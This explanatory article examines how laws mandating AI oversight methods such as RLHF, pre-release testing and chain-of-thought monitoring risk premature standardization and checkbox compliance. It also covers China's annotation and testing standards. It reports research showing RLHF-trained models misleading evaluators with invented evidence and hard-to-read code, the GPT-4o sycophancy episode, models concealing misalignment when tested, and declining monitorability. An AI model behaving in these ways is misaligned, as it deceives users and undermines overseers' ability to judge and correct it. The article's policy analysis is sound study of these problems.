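# Premature standardization and checkbox compliance when AI oversight methods are required by law

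## What it means to require an AI oversight method by law

An AI oversight method is a procedure that people, or tools acting for them, use to judge and correct what an AI system does in training or in use. AI developers worked out most of these methods for their own purposes and applied them as they saw fit, but governments have begun to require some of them by law. Critics worry about premature standardization, in which a law or technical standard locks in a method before anyone knows that it works or while it is still changing. They also worry about checkbox compliance, in which a company follows the letter of a rule without achieving its purpose.

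*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a book chapter on regulating the most capable ("frontier") AI models, gives three reasons for not leaving oversight to the companies. Market pressure will probably lead them to spend too little on safety. A bad failure would harm other people, and the damage might exceed what the developer could ever pay. And democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that could change society this much. These reasons support having some law, but they don't settle what it should require, which is a harder question.

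### The methods

Five oversight methods come up often. With human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With AI feedback, another AI system does the rating, usually based on written principles. Testing before release checks for dangerous abilities or behavior while the developer can still hold the model back. Monitoring in use tracks what a released system does and what its users do with it. In an outside audit, someone who does not work for the company examines the system or how the company handles it.

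All five are still changing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes how companies test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons or mount a serious cyberattack. It calls itself a snapshot of current practice because the science of these tests is advancing so fast. A statute that copied it in 2025 would have written that year's practice into law.

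### Four things a law can require

The standard way of sorting such laws is older than chatbots. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and pointed out that a regulator can step in at any of the three. For AI it helps to add a fourth kind of mandate, which holds a company to its own published promises. With an invented example of each:

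- A named method: "Developers must train every chatbot with human feedback."
- A measured result: "A chatbot must refuse 99 percent of the requests on an official list of dangerous ones."
- A management process: "Developers must identify the hazards of each model, write down how they will control them, and review the document every year."
- Adherence to the company's own plan: "A developer that publishes a safety framework must do what the framework promises."

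The last two look alike, but the difference matters. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which Coglianese and Lazer use as a case, requires heavy users to study how they use the chemicals, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorized planner certify it. The law does not require anyone to follow the plan. It also keeps the plans confidential, so neighbors cannot pressure companies to follow them. Federal rules on chemical accidents go further by allowing environmental inspectors to arrive unannounced and check whether a plant is following its own risk plan.

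Coglianese and Lazer argue that the kind of mandate that suits an industry depends on two conditions. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, it should set a required result and let firms choose how to achieve it. If the firms are much alike and their technology is stable, it can require a specific method. If neither condition holds, the best remaining option is to require a management process, since firms know far more about their own risks than the regulator does.

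Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in that last category. The same kind of technology is used to read X-rays, recommend films and write code, and it keeps changing. Their example of a fixed rule that misfires is a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, and the ban may prevent a developer from finding that out. They allow exceptions for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can take the same test as any other brake.

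The argument for requiring a process is partly one of elimination, since rules that specify methods or results fit AI badly. That doesn't show that a required process makes anything safer. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged in 2003 that firms will probably not follow through on the expensive parts of their plans unless the regulator can get them to take the public goal seriously when they plan, and then to carry the plan out.

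### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Laws rarely specify technical details. Instead, they rely on technical standards, which are documents that a recognized body writes by consensus and that set out rules or guidelines for doing something. Two that recur in AI law are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. Neither is mandatory in itself. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports interviews with 50 experts on AI standards, who said that few companies adopt the international ones unprompted. Standards can gain legal force in four main ways.

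The most direct way to require an oversight method by law is for a statute to refer to a standard. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual American sequence, in which industry engineers converge on a practice, a private standards body writes it up, and a law then refers to the document. As first passed, Colorado's AI Act, for example, required companies that use certain AI systems to run a risk management program in line with the NIST framework, ISO 42001 or a recognized equivalent. According to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of such state laws, a working group later proposed removing those references. Other states refer to standards without requiring companies to follow them. California requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they use standards, and Texas offers a legal defense to companies that comply with them.

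The European Union prefers to pass a general law first and commission the standards afterwards. Companies that follow the resulting standard get a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies may still prove compliance another way, but Roberts and Ziosi expect most to follow the standards, and they call the European ones "de facto mandatory". A bill in Washington State includes a similar presumption for the NIST framework and ISO 42001.

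A regulator can also make a voluntary standard binding in practice through its filing requirements. This happens when a company must file a safety assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the officials who handle the filing expect the assessment to follow that standard. China's rules for generative AI work roughly this way.

The fourth route is through negligence lawsuits and needs no legislature. When someone sues a company for negligence, the court has to decide what reasonable care required, and industry standards are useful evidence. Fryc concludes that the NIST and ISO documents are becoming de facto legal requirements. That may prove correct, but the decisions cited for the general principle involve a school district and a cruise line. Following a standard also does not always protect a company. Courts have made exceptions where a manufacturer met the industry standard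 but resisted a safer design to save money, or knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

The people who decide what a standard contains are often not the people who make it binding, which makes a seat on the drafting committee valuable. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

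### Two ways to fail

A hypothetical law shows how the two failures differ. Before releasing any chatbot, developers would have to ask it 1,000 published questions about making weapons, and they could not release it if it answered more than ten.

Company A runs the test honestly and fixes every problem it finds. But its product is now more than a chatbot. It browses the web, writes code and sends email on its own, and none of the 1,000 questions covers those abilities. This is premature standardization. The company did nothing wrong, but the legal text wasn't updated as the technology changed.

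Company B sells a plain chatbot, the kind of product the legislators had in mind, in the first month of the law, when the questions are still a fair test. It trains its model to recognize those 1,000 questions and refuse them. The model passes, but when a user rewords one of the questions, it answers. This is checkbox compliance, because the company met the rule while defeating its purpose, even though the rule was up to date.

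Company B's score also illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Refusing the 1,000 questions was decent evidence of caution only as long as nobody trained specifically for those questions. If Company B advertises its perfect score as proof that the product is safe, it is safety-washing, which means presenting work or scores as safety progress when they show little or none. Critics often use a related, older term, "ethics washing", against companies that sign up to voluntary AI principles.

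Company A's predicament has a real precedent in American meat inspection. Laws from the early twentieth century required government inspectors in meat plants to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a procedure nicknamed "poke and sniff". People later came to worry most about microbial contamination, which even a perfectly diligent inspector can miss this way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat processors to identify the points in production where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and to set a limit for each point. The law still required the carcass inspections when Coglianese and Lazer wrote in 2003.

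Many real companies are like Company B too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a synthesis of empirical research, uses the term "symbolic compliance" for when companies adopt committees, documents and reviews to satisfy a regulator while their practices and risks stay much the same. According to the paper, researchers have also documented this pattern well outside AI.

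Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, compares standards that prescribe a procedure with standards that set an outcome, and finds a weakness in each. Because auditors can easily verify that a procedure took place, companies are tempted to perform it superficially. Outcome standards leave more room for ingenuity, but they are harder to audit and companies can game them, as Company B did. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest adding duties on the organization as a whole. Companies would have to make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems, and could not conclude that a system is safe merely because they had completed a checklist. That is surely the right attitude, but it is not obvious how an inspector would detect a company that drew this conclusion anyway.

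### Precise rules and flexible ones

Legislators who accept both concerns still face competing considerations when choosing between specific rules and broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* illustrates the difference with traffic law. If the limit is 70 miles an hour, drivers know in advance what the law allows, and a speed camera can enforce it. If the law requires driving "at a reasonable speed", drivers have to work out what that means, and someone has to judge each case afterwards.

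The chapter's example of a rule for AI is that developers must evaluate a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and its example of a principle is that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Precision is a matter of degree, since even the rule doesn't specify which capabilities to evaluate or which tests to use. To write a precise rule, policymakers must already know what adequate behavior looks like, and they must rewrite the rule as the technology changes. A principle spares them both tasks by leaving interpretation to the companies, which are more likely to have the expertise, but this creates a gap in accountability.

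A standard must either change as fast as AI does or rely on vague phrases like "state of the art", which tell a user or an auditor very little. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that AI capabilities shift significantly every few months. But interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Their case study covers only fairness in language models, but the timetable does not depend on the subject. They conclude that traditional standards bodies should leave cutting-edge testing methods to quicker institutions, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, and limit themselves to problems that are already well understood.

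*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) responds to the objection that it is too early for standards in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It concedes that individual techniques will come and go, but argues that software tools do too, and general habits of good programming have outlasted many of them. It also argues that if standards wait, the field can grow too large and varied to organize. This is a decent argument for starting early on guidelines that researchers can keep revising, but a weaker one for a statute, which is harder to revise.

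Flexible laws can also fail. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when the law is general and no standard exists, the company selling the system usually decides what counts as accurate or fair enough. Its internal documents become the working meaning of the law, and the first courts to hear a case will probably look to them. The article cites the Dutch tax authority as a warning, because its fraud-scoring algorithm wrongly accused about 26,000 families. There was no standard outside the agency to measure the system against. A published limit on errors might have forced an earlier correction, though it is impossible to know whether one would have prevented the false accusations.

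American hiring law shows that a precise rule, if nobody updates it, can leave companies to decide what the law means, a problem usually blamed on vague rules. Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, does not specify how to tell whether a hiring test discriminates, but federal guidelines from 1978 do. They set out how to compare pass rates between groups, how large a gap counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. The guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests, and no agency has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Employers with AI hiring tools therefore still work under the 1978 text and, according to Just Security, work out for themselves whatever does not fit.

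## A hypothetical law that defines alignment as training on human feedback

A legislature can also fix an oversight method in law by writing it into a definition. Suppose that in early 2023 a legislature had passed a law that said, "A language model is aligned if its developer has trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback," and that allowed companies to sell only aligned models.

No real bill appears to define alignment as training on human feedback. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mentions reinforcement learning only to count its computation towards the threshold that makes a model a "frontier model", according to the text published by the legal website Counsel Stack. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, instead bases its standard on results, treating risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

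Still, a sensible legislator could have defined alignment as RLHF, because the goal itself is hard to define and it is much easier to check whether a company carried out the training. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, finds that the closest thing to an accepted account of alignment is that AI should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and he considers even that incomplete. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, adopted the same three criteria at OpenAI but struggled to measure honesty and harmlessness. They had no way to test honesty, so they checked whether the model's statements were true. They also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because the raters had to guess how someone might use it.

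The method also had good results. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. In 85 percent of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. By mid-2023, RLHF was the central method for finetuning the leading language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

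Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret laws, warns that how a law defines AI can have outsized effects on the law's scope and enforcement. A legal definition of alignment could have the same effects, whereas a recommendation would not.

### How the training works

RLHF starts from a model that already gives usable answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI produced that model by training GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts.

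The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairs of answers, and each pair records which answer the person preferred, but not why.

The second step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

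loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the order the person chose. The formula has no term for truth or safety, which affect the loss only as far as they influenced the person's choice.

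In the third step the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise the average of:

r(answer) − β · log( p_new(answer) / p_start(answer) )

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and p_start is the probability before the third step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its size. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with a β of 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one purpose of the penalty is to keep the model's answers close to the kind the reward model saw in training.

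### What an inspector could check

Most of this leaves records, which makes it attractive to a regulator. But the records mostly concern whether each step took place.

| Step | What an inspector could confirm | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | Contracts, instructions to raters, number of comparisons | Whether the raters can recognize a bad answer, and whether they see dangerous prompts |
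| Fitting the reward model | The loss, and how often the model predicts people's choices | Whether high scores go to good answers of kinds the raters never saw |
| Maximizing the reward | Training logs, the value of β | How the finished model behaves |

A company could train a model by RLHF and satisfy every item in the middle column while barely changing the model. This would happen if it set β so high that the penalty outweighed nearly any reward.

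The instructions to raters matter just as much, and the definition doesn't mention them. When a user asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their raters put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They openly explained that this let them postpone some difficult design decisions. The hypothetical law would accept either instruction, as well as an instruction to prefer whichever answer keeps the user chatting longest.

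Even an honest company's numbers would be hard to judge. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70 percent of the choices made by raters they had not learned from. Because the definition sets no level of quality, it provides no way to decide whether those rates are good enough for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

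Casper and colleagues proposed a more useful approach, based on a list of details that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors. The list covers how the company chose and trained its raters, how it picked the examples, how it handled disagreement, and how both the reward model and the finished model performed in adversarial testing. A law based on this list would give an inspector something to evaluate. But the most valuable item, adversarial testing of the finished model, would be just as valuable for a model trained without RLHF.

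### The same law in 2026

Developers have moved beyond the method they used in 2022. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), companies now combine human feedback with AI feedback and judge a model's answers against specifications they wrote in advance. Some systems also consult those specifications before they answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has a chapter on RLHF, but the chapter also covers AI feedback and a family of "direct preference" methods.

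These direct methods show how a definition can exclude something for no good reason. They train the model directly on the same human comparisons that RLHF uses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Even if the same people made the same judgments, a court that read the statute literally would have to find the model unaligned because the developer left out those two steps.

AI feedback is harder to classify. A developer that had replaced its human raters with an AI system would seem to fail the test. Its lawyers could reply that AI feedback still depends on people, who write the instructions and produced the rating system's training data, a point Casper and colleagues made in a different context. A judge would then have to decide what legislators meant by "human feedback", though they had probably never considered the question. Training on written policies has the same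 problem. If a company made its model safer by improving its policy and having an AI system apply it, the improvement would not count under the law.

In reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, a program can run a piece of code or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, and the result can serve as the reward with no person involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company mixes reward signals when it updates ChatGPT. It considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published Model Spec, and whether users like them. A company that relied on automatic checks alone would break the hypothetical law, but it could comply by adding a short round of RLHF before a far longer round with automatic rewards, which the definition would not cover. The certificate would then describe a small and perhaps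 unimportant part of the training. This is arguably worse than excluding a good method, because buyers would rely on the certificate.

An inspector could not settle the matter from a current safety document either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the first-stage training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. It does not give the share of that grading that came from human feedback.

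Some protections lie outside the model's training. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that companies increasingly rely on content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring around the model, and that the market was therefore outpacing the rules. He was criticizing New York's RAISE bill, which at that stage required testing, risk mitigation and audits but, on his account, no particular training method. His complaint fits the hypothetical law much better, because a company could spend heavily on filters and monitoring without coming any closer to meeting the law's definition of alignment.

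### Models that would pass and still be unsafe

Casper and colleagues had already explained in 2023 why the definition would certify unsafe models. They divided the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix and those that would require a different or additional method, though they acknowledged that the two groups were not sharply separated. One fixable problem was that raters may not see enough. In an earlier experiment, raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked like grasping.

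The more worrying problems are those that "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls fundamental. People cannot reliably judge difficult work, even with plenty of time. In one study the paper cites, raters with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. People can also be misled, and the reward model learns what people approve of, so training rewards misleading answers that win approval. The remedy for these problems has to come from outside RLHF, and a law that equates RLHF with alignment gives companies no reason to fund it.

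This was partly a prediction at the time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The other had learned from evaluators' judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs.

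The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and the students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct judgments.

After RLHF, people approved of the models' work more often, but its correctness barely improved. They also became worse at judging it:

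| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

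The result came from changes in the answers, not from less effort by the evaluators. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and at defending a wrong choice consistently. The programming model produced tangled code that was hard to read but passed the students' simple tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the student tried but only 27 percent of the official ones. The version written before RLHF passed 58 percent of the official tests, and the student caught its error.

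The second row of the table poses the biggest problem for the hypothetical law. The raters who supplied the training data had no time limit, and the trained model still misled the people who judged it later, so amending the law to give raters more time may not be enough. The programming row is weaker evidence because a strict inspector might not count its training signal as human feedback. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests instead, since they had seen that their evaluators also relied on simple tests.

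The models were also small by the standards of 2024, and the evaluators worked fast. So the experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can make a model more misleading, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Wen and colleagues ran one more comparison that bears on the statute. When they rewarded verified correctness instead of an imitation of human approval, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. For tasks with a checkable answer, then, the law would have required the worse reward and excluded the better one. (Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such answer.)

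On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it added that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

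Clicks on a thumbs-up button are human feedback, so if alignment means training on such feedback, the withdrawn version was arguably more aligned than the one that replaced it. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so the failure can't be attributed entirely to the buttons. The update also got through review. It did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers who had spent time with the model felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. It released the update, a decision that it later called wrong.

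The newer mixture of methods has not removed these failures. Kolt and colleagues report in 2026 that AI systems still flatter users, state falsehoods and give in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Some recognize when they are being tested for safety and sometimes conceal their misalignment. The paper reviews other people's research on systems with several kinds of training, so it can't show that human feedback caused any of the failures. It is still enough to refute the definition, because that takes only one unsafe model whose training included human feedback.

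### A second method that aged quickly

The problem is not unique to RLHF, since a method that many researchers recommended in 2025 has aged faster. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps and look for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) presented this as a new opportunity for AI safety, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Legislators look for this kind of broad endorsement.

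The title also called the opportunity "fragile", and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why. On hard enough tasks, a model has to work through the problem in writing, which makes its reasoning visible. But a change in the rewards during training could make the text less informative, and a new design could let the model reason without words. The paper also described measuring monitorability efficiently as an open problem. A law passed that year could therefore have required companies to read the reasoning, but there would have been no settled way to check whether reading it still worked.

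In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Several OpenAI researchers had signed the 2025 warning, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The model card came 14 months after that warning, which is less than the 18 months that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave as the shortest time for producing an ISO standard.

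The method still has some value. OpenAI based its finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and it also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still monitors written reasoning, but it is calling for ways to audit alignment that do not depend on it. A company under a 2025 mandate could comply fully by reading every line of its model's reasoning, even as that reasoning became less informative.

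A reasonable counterargument is that a legal duty to preserve readable reasoning might have slowed its decline, since readability depends partly on how developers choose to train their models. But that would be a different mandate, because it would require a result: monitors must still be able to catch misbehavior, and someone would have to measure whether they can.

### A floor instead of a definition

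Defenders of a human-feedback mandate can fairly object that the hypothetical law is a badly drafted version of a good idea. A better draft might read: "Before releasing a chatbot, a developer must train it on human judgments of its answers, or show that another method works at least as well." This version would set a minimum requirement without declaring any model aligned, and developers could still add AI feedback, automatic checks or anything else.

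A legal duty to train on human feedback might have done some good in 2023. Without it, a careless company could have released something like the original GPT-3, and InstructGPT was clearly better. InstructGPT was more truthful and produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, although it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Kirgis (2025), in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, thinks that RLHF encourages flattery and deception, but he concedes that developers have to choose some form of training and that human preference data is about as good a starting point as any.

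The law would probably have had only a modest benefit, because the best-known developers were already using RLHF. Casper and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them. A legal minimum would mainly have affected companies that were behind, which is a reasonable aim, but it would not have made the most capable models safer.

By 2026 the law's effect would depend almost entirely on the second half of the sentence. A developer that trains mostly with AI feedback and automatic checks would have to show that its method works at least as well as human feedback, and a regulator would have to decide what "works" means. The easiest test would be to ask people which model's answers they prefer. Wen and colleagues' models improved on that kind of test while people became worse at spotting the models' mistakes.

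## China's standards for human annotation and safety testing

The closest real counterpart to a human-feedback law is a pair of Chinese national standards that took effect on November 1, 2025. They cover the people who label training data for generative AI and the tests that a finished model has to pass. The service standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The annotation standard, GB/T 45674-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*, 2025), covers annotation, which means labeling, rating or writing the examples that developers use to train a model.

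Neither standard requires RLHF. Under the service standard, companies should make the safety of a model's answers one of their main measures of quality during training, and the standard lists fine-tuning on annotated safety data as one way to do so. If a company does use annotated data, the standards govern who may produce it, who must approve it and when the company must discard it.

### How binding a "recommended" standard is

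A commercial catalog lists the annotation standard, *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025), as recommended, which is what the T in GB/T means. Neither standard sets any penalty, and both get their force from China's filing system.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI (the last still a draft at the time) require developers to file information with a government registry and pass a security self-assessment. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the contents of this assessment for generative AI in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies that filed were to assess themselves by the document's methods and submit the report. The service standard grew out of this document and is partly intended to support filing, testing and evaluation, according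 to its introduction.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that most generative AI models needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before public release. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the regulator also makes companies submit their models for government testing, which also covers training data and safety processes. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reports that the reviews cover start-ups as well as large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

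These accounts predate the 2025 standards, but the filing system still operates. On November 11, 2025, the regulator released its filing information for September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025). A month later, the Journal reported that every AI model operating in China must pass a test on banned topics. According to 9to5Mac (2025), this includes Qwen3, the Alibaba model optimized for Apple's devices.

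The service standard is nearly a requirement for bringing a consumer chatbot to market, but it doesn't cover systems that companies use only internally. The annotation standard is less binding because the service standard mentions it only as an optional companion. The service standard repeats the most important annotation rules, but not the numerical ones, such as the share of safety examples. CSET, the Georgetown University center that translated the service standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing intensely and updating their models quickly.

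### Rules for the people who label

Under the service standard, annotators must train in the relevant laws, the labeling rules and how to check quality and safety, then pass an exam before they may label data. The company must retrain and re-examine them periodically. The person who labels an item may not also review it. The annotation standard adds an arbitrator, who decides when annotators disagree, and a supervisor, who spot-checks everyone's work.

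How closely people check annotated data depends on its purpose. Functional annotation teaches a model to do a task, such as describing Beijing to a tourist. People check a sample from each batch of this data, redo the batch if they find inaccurate content, and discard it if they find illegal content. Safety annotation teaches a model to answer risky questions safely, and at least one reviewer must approve every item.

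Some of these items are preference data, which is used in RLHF. The annotation standard defines preference data as annotators' ratings or rankings of different answers to the same prompt. According to a note, reinforcement learning can use the bad answers to make similar ones less likely. In one of the standard's examples, a user asks how to download pirated software. The good answer declines, cites copyright law and suggests free legal alternatives. The bad answer points out how much money piracy saves, warns about viruses and gives download addresses.

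For a pair like this, the reviewer has to confirm that the good answer contains none of the listed risks and deals sensibly with the request. That is easier than deciding which of two decent answers is better, which OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT often disagreed about. The check is also narrower, and an answer can pass it while being misleading in a way no reviewer notices.

The definition of annotation includes automatic labeling, so an AI system could write or rank the answers. A person still has to approve each safety item, which is manageable for 10,000 items but very expensive for ten million. A company that relies on AI feedback therefore has a reason to keep its official safety dataset small.

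### What changed between the draft and the final text

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft of the annotation standard, was stricter in several places.

| Rule | 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of preference data | Ratings or rankings of answers, used to improve a model by reinforcement learning or other methods | Same ratings or rankings, with reinforcement learning only in a note |
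| Share of safety items | Should be at least 30 percent of fine-tuning annotations | Should be at least 3 percent of all annotations |
| Human approval | At least one reviewer for each safety item | Unchanged |
| Faulty batches | Void if more than 5 percent of safety items fail review | Unchanged |
| Separation of roles | Nobody may hold two roles in the same task | The labeler and the reviewer must be different people |
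| Checks on annotators | Question a random sample of them, and check records | Check records |

The safety share fell from 30 percent to 3 percent, or from 30,000 examples to 3,000 in a dataset of 100,000. The final text also recommends at least 200 examples for each of 31 types of risk, or 6,200 in total, so the 3 percent figure calls for more only when a dataset exceeds about 207,000 examples. Even then it has little force, because the standard tells inspectors to look up the safety share but doesn't require a company to meet it to pass.

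The draft listed three drafting organizations, none of them an AI company. The final version lists dozens, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and the video company Kuaishou. Neither document records who proposed lowering the number, so it is unclear whether the companies pushed for the change.

Cutting the 30 percent quota was probably right. A company could have met it with thousands of nearly identical refusals, and the draft gives no evidence that 30 percent is better than 10. Writing that number into the standard would have been a clear case of premature standardization. Removing the interviews is harder to defend, because an interview can reveal that an annotator never understood the rules, while a training log only records attendance.

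The two 2025 standards also omit a useful requirement from TC260's 2024 document, which obliged companies to give annotators "adequate and reasonable time" for each task. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed that time alone is not enough, but a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of items a day has even less chance of catching a misleading answer.

The rule on faulty batches remained, but it can discourage thorough review because the organization that produces a batch also reviews it. In a batch of 1,000 safety items, 50 failures are acceptable but a 51st invalidates the whole batch, so a reviewer who has already found 50 has little incentive to look hard for another.

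### The tests a model has to pass

The service standard sorts unacceptable content into 31 types of risk. Eight fall under "socialist core values", ranging from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

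The assessment uses three banks of questions, all of which need an update at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

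Suppose that 8 percent of a model's answers to the first kind of question are unacceptable. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 80 of them, and the model passes if there are no more than 100. If each answer has the same independent chance p of being unacceptable, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ (k = 0 to 100) C(1000, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(1000 − k)

C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of 1,000. For p = 0.08, the formula gives about 99 percent. Other values show how sharply the test separates models:

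| True share of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing one sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

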